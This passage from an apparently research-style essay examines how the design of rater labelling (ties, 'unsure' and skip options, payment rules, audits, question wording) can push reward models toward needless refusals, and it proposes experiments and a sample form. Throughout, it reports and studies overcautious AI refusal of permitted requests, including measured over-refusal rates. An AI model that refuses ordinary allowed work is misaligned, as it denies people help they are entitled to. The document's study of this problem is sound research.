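The last row shows how forcing a choice could create a bias toward refusals. The refusal wins about 56% of the time, even though four times as many raters with a clear preference chose the answer. In the earlier training example, a majority of about that size was enough to make a model refuse most prompts. But this bias would arise only if raters pick the refusal when they have no preference, and nobody seems to have shown that they do.

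Dropping the ties gives the right gap here because Davidson's model assumes that ties don't affect the ratio of wins to losses, but it wastes 40 of the 90 labels. More information is lost when each pair has only one label, because dropping a tie then removes the whole pair, and the reward model trains mostly on clear wins.

According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 left out pairs of similar responses when they trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chat model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Discarding these pairs makes sense if the alternative is to name a winner anyway. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained models to translate and summarise, and the models did worse when the training data included nearly equal pairs with a winner named for each. When the researchers marked the same pairs as ties and used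 Davidson's formula, or a similar one, the models did about as well as those trained only on clear wins.

The version with ties was also better at recognising when two translations were about equally good. In one comparison, it identified 68% of new tied pairs, while a model trained only on clear wins identified 46%. But the researchers used automatic scores to choose the tied pairs, so their results don't cover raters who click "tie" because they don't know or don't care.

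Reward models can similarly favor one response strongly when annotators see a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested several on MultiPref, where annotators could declare a tie. In pairs that most annotators had called a tie, Skywork-Reward, a public reward model, gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning. That average was only somewhat higher, at 84%, in pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

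### Whether a tie means equal quality

Davidson's model assumes that ties are most common between responses of similar quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three collections of Arena votes in which 30–40% of comparisons were draws. They tested four systems for rating models. On average, each system's predictions of results improved by about 1–3% in relative terms when it ignored draws.

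In a sample of 3,000 comparisons, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a draw. This makes sense for a question like "What is the capital of France?", which weak and strong models will answer the same way.

However, Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were concentrated between models with small margins of victory. The two studies measured closeness differently, which may explain the conflict. Tang and colleagues' data had only wins, losses and draws, so the draws probably include votes that both responses were bad.

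A rater who marks an answer and a refusal as tied may think both are bad or be unable to judge the answer, since the two responses differ too much for similarity to explain the tie. In either case, the reward model shouldn't learn that they are equally good.

### How often raters say "unsure"

The best figures on paid raters' use of "unsure" come from safety labelling. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people in the United States judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered "yes" (unsafe), "no" (safe) or "unsure" to 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 raters and 36,400 overall ratings.

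About 6% of the overall ratings were "unsure", 33% were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe". The 6% understates how often raters had doubts, because the researchers counted an overall rating as "unsure" only if the rater had not answered "yes" to any question. If a rater was unsure about bias but answered "yes" for misinformation, the overall rating was "unsafe".

How a developer handles "unsure" ratings can bias the labels toward caution. In these data, treating every "unsure" rating as unsafe would raise the unsafe share from 33% to 39%, while dropping those ratings would raise it to about 35%.

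The majority of raters disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34% of the conversations, and the raters were usually less cautious than the expert. In 30% the expert called the reply unsafe and the raters called it safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. This is some evidence that raters are not overly cautious with sensitive material, although they were not choosing between a refusal and an answer. An "unsure" option may also have helped nervous raters avoid wrongly calling a reply unsafe.

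It would be useful to know whether inexperienced or hurried raters say "unsure" more often. Researchers could investigate some of this because the dataset records how long raters took, along with their age, gender and ethnic group. It also records whether raters were familiar with the topic, which could help distinguish those who lacked knowledge from those who made little effort.

AI judges also differ in how they use such options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice would have hidden these answers. Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge that declared ties much less often. They looked at pairs of responses to provocative prompts where one response complied, the other refused, and annotators had disagreed. The judge chose the response that complied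 68% of the time and declared a tie only 13% of the time.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether letting human raters skip, tie or reject both responses changes how often they choose refusals. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated adding a "no preference" option to comparisons in general. The option made estimates more precise but made real differences look smaller, because the simulated observers chose it whenever they couldn't see a small difference. The simulation counted each "no preference" answer as half a vote for each side, which has the same effect as the half wins in the earlier table.

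### Google's no-skip rule

In December 2024, Google stopped letting GlobalLogic raters who assessed responses from its chat model, Gemini, skip prompts outside their expertise. Earlier guidelines had told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new guidelines said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

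Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a specialised cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. Raters could still skip a task if it was missing essential information, such as the whole response, or contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better able to judge it.

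In Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), Google spokesperson Shira McNamara defends the ratings by saying that, besides judging facts, raters give valuable feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect Google's algorithms. A spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters only had to rate what they understood.

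Google's defence is reasonable for formatting, because a rater can notice a broken table without knowing cardiology. It is weaker for judgements of overall quality. A rater with no medical training understands every word of "Please ask your doctor" but perhaps only half of a detailed answer about heart rhythm drugs. If they rate only the parts they understand, they could prefer the refusal because they can vouch for all of it, or the answer if the half they understand is clear and helpful.

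The required note could limit the damage if Google gave those ratings less weight or compared them with ratings from experts, but Google has not explained in its published replies what it does with the notes. Raters could also still use the exception for harmful content to avoid some of the tasks where they might most fear approving the wrong thing. The case is an example of what a developer may ask of raters, but Google has not published figures on how the rule changed the ratings, so it is unclear whether raters became more favourable to refusals.

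### Paying raters to skip when they should

A skip button works badly if pay discourages raters from using it honestly. Raters who earn nothing for a skipped task will guess, and *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) argues that developers need to pay for "unsure" answers to keep workers honest. But raters who earn the full amount for skipping may skip everything.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes skipping worthwhile only when a worker's confidence is below a chosen threshold, T. The developer hides G questions with known answers among the rest and pays according to those. If the worker gets any of them wrong, the bonus is zero. Otherwise, with C correct answers and a maximum bonus of M, it is

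bonus = M × T^(G − C)

In Shah and Zhou's example, T is 0.5, there are three known-answer questions and the maximum bonus is 80 cents. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. A skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

To see why the rule works, suppose a worker's bonus is s. Skipping the next question keeps it at s. A correct answer multiplies it by 1 ÷ T and a wrong answer reduces it to zero, so a worker with confidence p can expect a bonus of p × s ÷ T from answering. That is more than s only if p is greater than T.

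A threshold of 0.5 is too low for a choice between two responses, because a coin flip is right half the time. Shah and Zhou used 0.75 in their simulations of two-option questions. With that threshold, three known-answer questions and a maximum bonus of 80 cents, the bonus starts at about 34 cents, and each correct answer multiplies it by 4/3.

Suppose a rater is 90% sure of two of these answers and 60% sure of the third.

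| What the rater does | Expected bonus |
|---|---|
| Answers the two surer questions and skips the third | 48.6 cents |
| Answers all three | 38.9 cents |
| Skips all three | 33.8 cents |
| Guesses all three by flipping a coin | 10 cents |

Raters don't know which questions count toward their payment, so they earn more on average by skipping any question they are less than 75% sure about. A lazy rater may still be tempted to skip everything for 33.8 cents, but adding known-answer questions lowers that payment, to about 4.5 cents with ten.

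Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine experiments on Mechanical Turk, with tasks such as labelling images and transcribing speech. Workers under the rule made far fewer errors on the questions they answered than workers who had no skip option and earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. The total cost was similar or lower. In the multiple-choice tasks, combining several workers' answers by majority vote also usually gave fewer errors, even though skipping left fewer answers to combine. But the experiments introduced the skip option and the payment rule together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

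The rule requires known answers, because the developer has to decide which responses were wrong before reducing a bonus to zero. The Mechanical Turk tasks had correct answers, which many preference labels lack. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to checking preference data, since raters can disagree without anyone being mistaken.

Developers could plant test items on which experts agree, but raters would then have to guess what the experts chose. A rater who prefers an answer about cleaning a rifle, but suspects the experts chose the refusal, would have a reason to skip the pair or choose the refusal too. If raters lose the whole bonus over one disagreement, they could become more afraid of blame, which a skip button should prevent. This rule seems better suited to narrower questions with definite answers, such as whether a response gets a fact wrong or whether the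 written policy allows a request.

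## Ways of collecting labels that resist the pull

Developers need to find out why their raters choose refusals before they pay for a remedy. A skip button or a longer time limit will not help a rater who prefers the answer but is afraid to approve it, and neither matters much if the question itself makes the refusal correct.

### An experiment to separate the causes

One experiment could test time pressure, fear of blame and question wording together. Researchers would randomly assign raters to eight groups, which cover every combination of these conditions:

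| Condition | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each pair | Five minutes | One minute |
| Audit rule | Raters lose money for approving harmful answers | Raters lose money for approving harmful answers or needless refusals |
| Question | "Which response is better overall?" | "Which response is less harmful?" |

Each rater would judge 30 pairs, each made up of a refusal and an answer. Experts would choose the prompts beforehand, including ten that the developer's policy clearly allows, ten that it clearly forbids and ten that it leaves open to argument. The audits would count only the clear cases, but raters wouldn't know which pairs those were.

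An ordinary refusal is quick to read and contains nothing to check. To test these two advantages separately, the researchers would pad half of the refusals to the length of the answers by restating the request and adding a long apology. The padding shouldn't include reasons or alternatives, because people mind explained refusals less.

The main test should also leave out partial answers, since people disagree about which ones count as refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators' agreement on partial refusals was only 48.57%. Clear refusals are easier to detect, even automatically. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, WildGuard, a model that detects refusals, matched the human label on 96.3% of the responses that annotators agreed about.

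Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refusals save effort | Hurried raters choose more refusals on every kind of prompt |
| Hurried raters guess | Hurried raters choose more refusals on allowed prompts and fewer on forbidden ones |
| Hurried raters pick the longer response | Hurried raters choose fewer short refusals, and padding removes the difference |
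| Raters fear blame | Raters choose more refusals when only harmful answers cost them money, especially on borderline prompts |
| The question favours refusing | Raters choose more refusals when asked about harm, whatever their time limit or audit rule |
| People dislike non-answers | When asked which response is better overall, raters in every group reject nearly all refusals on allowed prompts, and many on forbidden ones |

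If refusals do save raters effort, padding them with extra text shows whether the saving comes from reading less or checking less. Hurried raters who want less to read should stop favoring refusals once they are padded, while those who want nothing to check should like padded refusals as much as short ones.

To estimate how many raters this would take, suppose that unhurried raters choose the refusal on 20% of allowed prompts, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 25% among hurried raters. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of labels they need from each half of the raters is

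n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

This formula treats every label as independent, but labels from the same rater tend to be similar. *Bias in the Loop*, which set the same standards for its experiment, allowed for 25% more data. Raters probably differ more in how they feel about refusals than in how they read a table of figures, so adding 50% seems safer. That gives 1,635 labels in each half, which requires about 164 raters if each judges ten allowed prompts.

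The same 328 raters can test all three conditions, because half of them see each version of each condition. If a pair takes three minutes on average and raters earn $20 an hour, all 9,840 labels would cost a little under $10,000. Testing whether two conditions interact is more expensive. The researchers would need about four times as many raters to detect that time pressure matters five points more under one audit rule than under the other.

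### How far researchers have tested the remedies

Developers can also change how they collect labels without waiting for this experiment. Most of the options have some supporting evidence, but little of it concerns refusals.

| Design | Cause it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for helpfulness and harm | Question wording | Tested on safety and helpfulness, but not on needless refusals |
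| Deciding first whether the model should refuse | Question wording and blame | Used on refusals, but nobody has isolated its effect |
| Equal justification for either choice | Effort | Proposal, with a related test on other labels |
| Audits that punish both errors | Blame | Proposal, with similar checks in use on other labels |
| Routing pairs to people with the right knowledge | Effort and ignorance | Tested on fact-checking |
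| Records of reading and response time | Effort | Tested on helpfulness labels |
| Evidence supplied by an AI assistant | Effort and ignorance | Tested on fact-checking |

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

If raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, a bare refusal can rank high for harmlessness and still rank low for helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers check each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they never had to decide how much harm to accept for more helpfulness. In the paper's example, someone asks how to become a serial killer. The fuller answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks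 ranks higher for harmlessness.

That decision comes later, in training. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harm labels, with costs above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. They then trained the chat model to earn the highest average reward it could while keeping its average cost under a limit. In effect, each response gets the score

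score = reward − λ × cost

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises during training while the model's average cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is under it.

In an invented example of why the weight matters, someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A good answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. A bare refusal has a reward of 0, but its cost is −4 because it is even less likely to hurt anyone.

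| λ | Score of the good answer | Score of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |

Both responses are safe, but the refusal scores higher whenever λ, the weight on harm, is above 1. Separate labels therefore won't prevent needless refusals if training weights harm too heavily. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than a weight that adjusts automatically.

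A developer could remove the refusal's advantage by treating negative costs as zero, but this might weaken safety training. When Dai and colleagues computed the cost with a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier instead, the model's harmlessness improved much less.

Separate questions made the labels more consistent. Workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful than the original, so it can't have learned to refuse everything. But the main results don't include a rate of needless refusals.

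A model trained on overall preferences became noticeably more helpful but gained much less in harmlessness. This result counts against the idea that asking workers a single question favours refusals. In this project, workers who weighed both qualities at once don't seem to have been too cautious.

The method takes more work than collecting one label per pair. Workers had trouble telling helpfulness and harmlessness apart, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. Only 70 of about 200 candidates passed the entry test, which required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. In a pilot study, de Langis and colleagues also found that people understood instructions about helpfulness more easily than those about harmlessness.

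Splitting a question can change the answers too. In the tweet experiment by Kern and colleagues, annotators flagged more hate speech and offensive language when each category had its own screen. A separate question about harm might likewise make raters report more of it, which would favor refusals. Developers should at least vary which question comes first.

### Deciding first whether the model should refuse

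Raters can't tell whether a refusal is needless unless they know what the policy requires. Before showing them either response, a developer can ask whether, under the policy, the model should answer the request, answer part of it or decline. If raters decide the model should answer, they ought to prefer any acceptable answer to a refusal. They also have less to fear from a reviewer, because they have already recorded a reason for approving the answer.

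For OpenAI's 2024 project, Mu and colleagues describe a policy that sorts requests into categories and specifies the right type of response for each. The model should comply when someone wants a hateful text classified, refuse briefly when someone wants malware, and decline with sympathy when someone asks for ways to hurt themselves.

Even with a detailed policy, it isn't always easy to decide whether the model should comply or refuse. An automatic system also sorted the training requests, and people agreed with it on 96% of those it marked for a sympathetic refusal, 90% of those marked for a brief refusal and 85% of those marked for compliance. The last figure is worrying because a person who wrongly decides that the model should refuse will then reward a needless refusal.

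Several people could make the decision by majority vote. If each is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 94% of the time. But people probably make the same mistakes on borderline requests, so the real gain would be smaller.

It may also help to have different people classify the requests and compare the responses. *Bias in the Loop* recommends a similar division for checking AI suggestions, in which one group decides whether a suggestion is wrong and another corrects it. Dividing the work would prevent raters from defending their own earlier decisions, which people in the accountability experiments did once they had committed to a position. But more people have to read each prompt.

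No one seems to have compared labels collected with and without this first decision. That decision isn't enough by itself, because OpenAI's annotators knew the policy well and the model trained on their labels still refused too much.

### Equal work for either choice

If a form asks for a reason only when raters prefer the answer, they can save work by choosing the refusal. Such extra work can affect accuracy, as in *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised study by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, where people corrected an AI less often when they also had to supply the right label. The researchers prepared greenhouse gas emissions figures with deliberate errors, and the 2,784 participants checked them as figures an AI had taken from company reports.

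People who had to enter a correction accepted more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and this small advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The extra work mainly changed which mistakes people made, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy might not notice a bias toward refusals.

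Paying for accuracy may not solve the problem. The researchers offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no clear difference. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best.

A simpler remedy is to ask for a reason after every label, whichever response wins. De Langis and colleagues did this by having raters pick from a short list that included "more helpful" and "less harmful". This shows the rule is practical, but they didn't test whether it changed raters' choices.

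Applying the same rule to both choices can still make one more work than the other. Typing "too risky" takes two seconds, while explaining why a page of instructions is acceptable could take a minute. Raters could instead mark the sentence that decided their choice or name the information that was missing, which takes about as long for either choice. If this adds 20 seconds to each label, 10,000 labels will take about 56 more hours.

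### Audits that catch both errors

If reviewers look only for harmful answers, raters who want to avoid blame have a reason to choose refusals. A developer can balance the risk by planting some test pairs with allowed requests, where experts agree the refusal should lose, and others with forbidden requests, where they agree the answer should lose.

The mix of allowed and forbidden requests in the test pairs affects raters' scores. If 90 of 100 pairs contain forbidden requests, a rater who always chooses the refusal will score 90% and look excellent. With 50 of each kind, the same rater will score 50%. The developer should also report error rates for allowed and forbidden requests separately, since a rater who is too cautious needs different advice from one who is too lenient.

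Test pairs are better for detecting a problem across a whole workforce than for judging one rater. Suppose a rater wrongly chooses the refusal on five of 20 allowed requests. Their true error rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%, so it would be unfair to dismiss them for this result. Pooling the results of 100 raters would give a much more precise estimate of the group's average error rate.

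Automatic checks can miss needless refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined tools that measure bias in a model's responses and found that those able to tell biased text from unbiased text score a refusal as a pass. A model that refuses more requests about one group of people can therefore look less biased against that group. One AI judge identified refusing as a possible harm in only about one refusal in fifteen. Another tool, which looks for words on a list of hurtful terms, flagged every refusal because it split "can't" in two and its list included "can".

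Nobody seems to have tested whether audits that punish both errors change how often raters choose refusals, so such audits remain a proposal. Similar checks are common, however. Dai and colleagues inspected at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels they checked. Mu and colleagues reviewed annotators' labels weekly and used the reviews to find gaps in the instructions. OpenAI planted refusals as losing responses to allowed requests, but it did so to correct the training data, not to test the annotators.

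On borderline requests, where experts disagree, a developer can instead show raters the same pair of responses twice and check whether they choose the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items, rewording others and varying the order. The developer shouldn't expect perfect consistency, since the typical rater in the harm ratings they studied gave clearly different scores to about 37% of the similar requests that rater had seen.

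Removing inconsistent raters can also skew the labels, since the more consistent raters in that dataset saw more harm. Before removing anyone, a developer should check how it would change how often refusals win comparisons.

Test pairs take up paid time and produce few new labels. If they make up 5% of the work, 500 labels in a 10,000-label project will go to test pairs. Raters may also learn to recognise them, so the developer has to keep writing new ones.

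### Raters who know the subject

Careful work and a good audit can't make up for missing knowledge. In *Bias in the Loop*, people caught 82% of the errors involving a misspelt number but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. On one table, where the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the subject, accuracy was 21%. A rater comparing a refusal with an answer about heart drugs may also lack the knowledge to judge the answer.

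A developer can send such pairs to people who know the subject if it can tell which pairs need them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used an AI system's confidence to decide when to use human labels. They had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from responses by the chat model Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human labels for those sentences and the AI's labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

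The human raters in this study had no special training in checking facts, so experts might have done even better. The researchers tested only factual accuracy, where the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. The same method could be risky for refusals. Older AI judges were more lenient toward ethical refusals than Arena users were, and if a newer judge shared this bias and was confident in its labels, people would never see the pairs it got wrong. The developer should therefore also send people some of the cases where the AI is confident.

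Experts are expensive, but they don't have to do the whole task. A pharmacist can check the facts in an answer about medicines without deciding whether the policy allows it, and a rater who knows the policy can do the rest.

### Records of what raters read

Records of what raters read, like those that de Langis and colleagues collected using blurred text, can show whether a rater who chose the refusal ever looked at the answer.

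The records are hard to interpret because slow reading isn't always careful reading. Raters who disagreed with each other spent 338 milliseconds a word, compared with 315 for those who agreed, and were more likely to go back and forth between the responses. The researchers think this reflects indecision. Rereading in general, however, was more common among raters who agreed.

Time spent on the task was also a poor measure of quality in *Bias in the Loop*. It had almost no correlation with accuracy, although people who took longer did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for their other characteristics.

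Developers could therefore look for raters who repeatedly choose refusals after opening almost none of the competing answers. They could also, as de Langis and colleagues suggest, ask raters a question about the end of each response, which raters often skip. Neither idea has been tried on refusals, since the study covered only helpfulness labels.

Blurred text slows people down. Of the 20 people who mentioned it in a pilot survey, eight liked it and seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down. De Langis and colleagues recommend paying raters more to make up for this. A developer should also be careful about punishing raters based on the records, because people who fear a timer may learn to move the mouse over text without reading it.

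### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant could make answers easier to check, which would reduce one of the refusal's advantages, but it could also persuade raters to accept its mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing raters different parts of an assistant's work on the sentences where its confidence was lowest.

Raters did best overall when they saw only the AI assistant's search results and the passages it had picked out as evidence. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant had reached the right conclusion, and didn't lower it when the assistant was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when it was right, but less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Combining labels from the raters who saw only the evidence with the AI's more confident labels gave 91.3% accuracy.

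In a later round, raters from the same pool had become much better at the task without help, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

In *Bias in the Loop*, participants with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors, and sceptical participants were more accurate overall. If a developer shows raters an AI's opinion, the labels may therefore depend partly on the raters' attitudes to AI.

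For preference labels, these results suggest showing raters the relevant part of the policy and sources for the facts, but not the assistant's view of which response is better. This is a proposal, because both studies were about checking facts and figures. An assistant could still bias the labels through the evidence it selects, for example by quoting only the policy's warnings.

### The danger of punishing every refusal

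A developer trying to reduce needless refusals could tell raters to mark all refusals down. That would teach the model to help with requests it should decline. Audits that penalize only needless refusals can have the same effect.

Mu and colleagues tested three models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. By OpenAI's automatic measure, about 31% of responses from the model trained only on helpfulness contained unsafe content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human safety labels and 4% for the one trained with AI-graded rules. But the model trained on human safety labels refused about 4.5% of 198 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while the other two each refused about 0.5%.

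The helpfulness-only model had no safety labels to learn from, but its training did not penalize refusals. A model trained to avoid every refusal might therefore do worse. It is better to penalize just the needless refusals, which developers can identify only if they keep forbidden requests in the data and let raters prefer good refusals.

### A form for a borderline medical question

One labelling form can combine several of these designs. In an invented example, a user says they take zopiclone, a sleeping tablet, and asks how many would be dangerous. The user may be worried about an accident or thinking of suicide. The developer's policy allows safety information about medicines but forbids giving amounts that would help someone overdose.

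One response tells the person not to exceed the prescribed dose and explains that taking more can slow their breathing, especially with alcohol or opioid painkillers. It says to call emergency services if they have already taken extra, and asks whether they are thinking of hurting themselves. It doesn't say how many tablets would be dangerous. The other response says it can't discuss doses and suggests seeing a doctor.

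The rater first sees the request and the relevant part of the policy, and answers the first question. The responses then appear in random order.

| Question | Choices | A careful rater's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What should the model do under the policy? | Answer fully, answer within limits, decline, can't tell | Answer within limits |
| Can you judge the medical facts? | Yes, or send them to a pharmacist | Send them to a pharmacist |
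| Does each response give the person something substantial that they asked for? | Yes, partly, no | Safety advice: partly. Refusal: no |
| Does each response contain anything the policy forbids? | Yes, no, unsure | No for both |
| Which response is more helpful? | Either response, or a tie | Safety advice |
| Which response should the model give under the policy? | Either response, equally good, neither acceptable, pass to someone else | Safety advice |
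| What decided it? | Mark a sentence or name what is missing | The sentence about alcohol and opioids |

The question about substance is based on *SORRY-Bench*, whose annotators counted a response as compliance if it had "substantial content that directly resolves the user's request". The "partly" option is for responses like this one, which are neither full answers nor refusals. People often disagree about such cases, so the developer shouldn't penalise a rater for choosing "yes" or "no" instead.

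The same form can also lead the rater to choose the refusal. If the first response had named a dangerous number of tablets, the rater would mark it as forbidden and choose the refusal, even though they might still judge the first response more helpful. If the pharmacist finds a serious mistake in the safety advice, the rater can reject both responses, and the developer will need a better one.

A second person reviews any label that conflicts with the rater's first decision, whether the rater said the model should answer and then chose the refusal, or said it should decline and then chose the answer. The reviewer also checks a random sample of the other labels.

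This form is a proposal, and it is slow to complete. If each pair takes five minutes instead of two, 1,000 pairs will need 50 more hours of work, plus the pharmacist's time. A developer could use the form only for sensitive requests and ask for a single overall preference on the rest.
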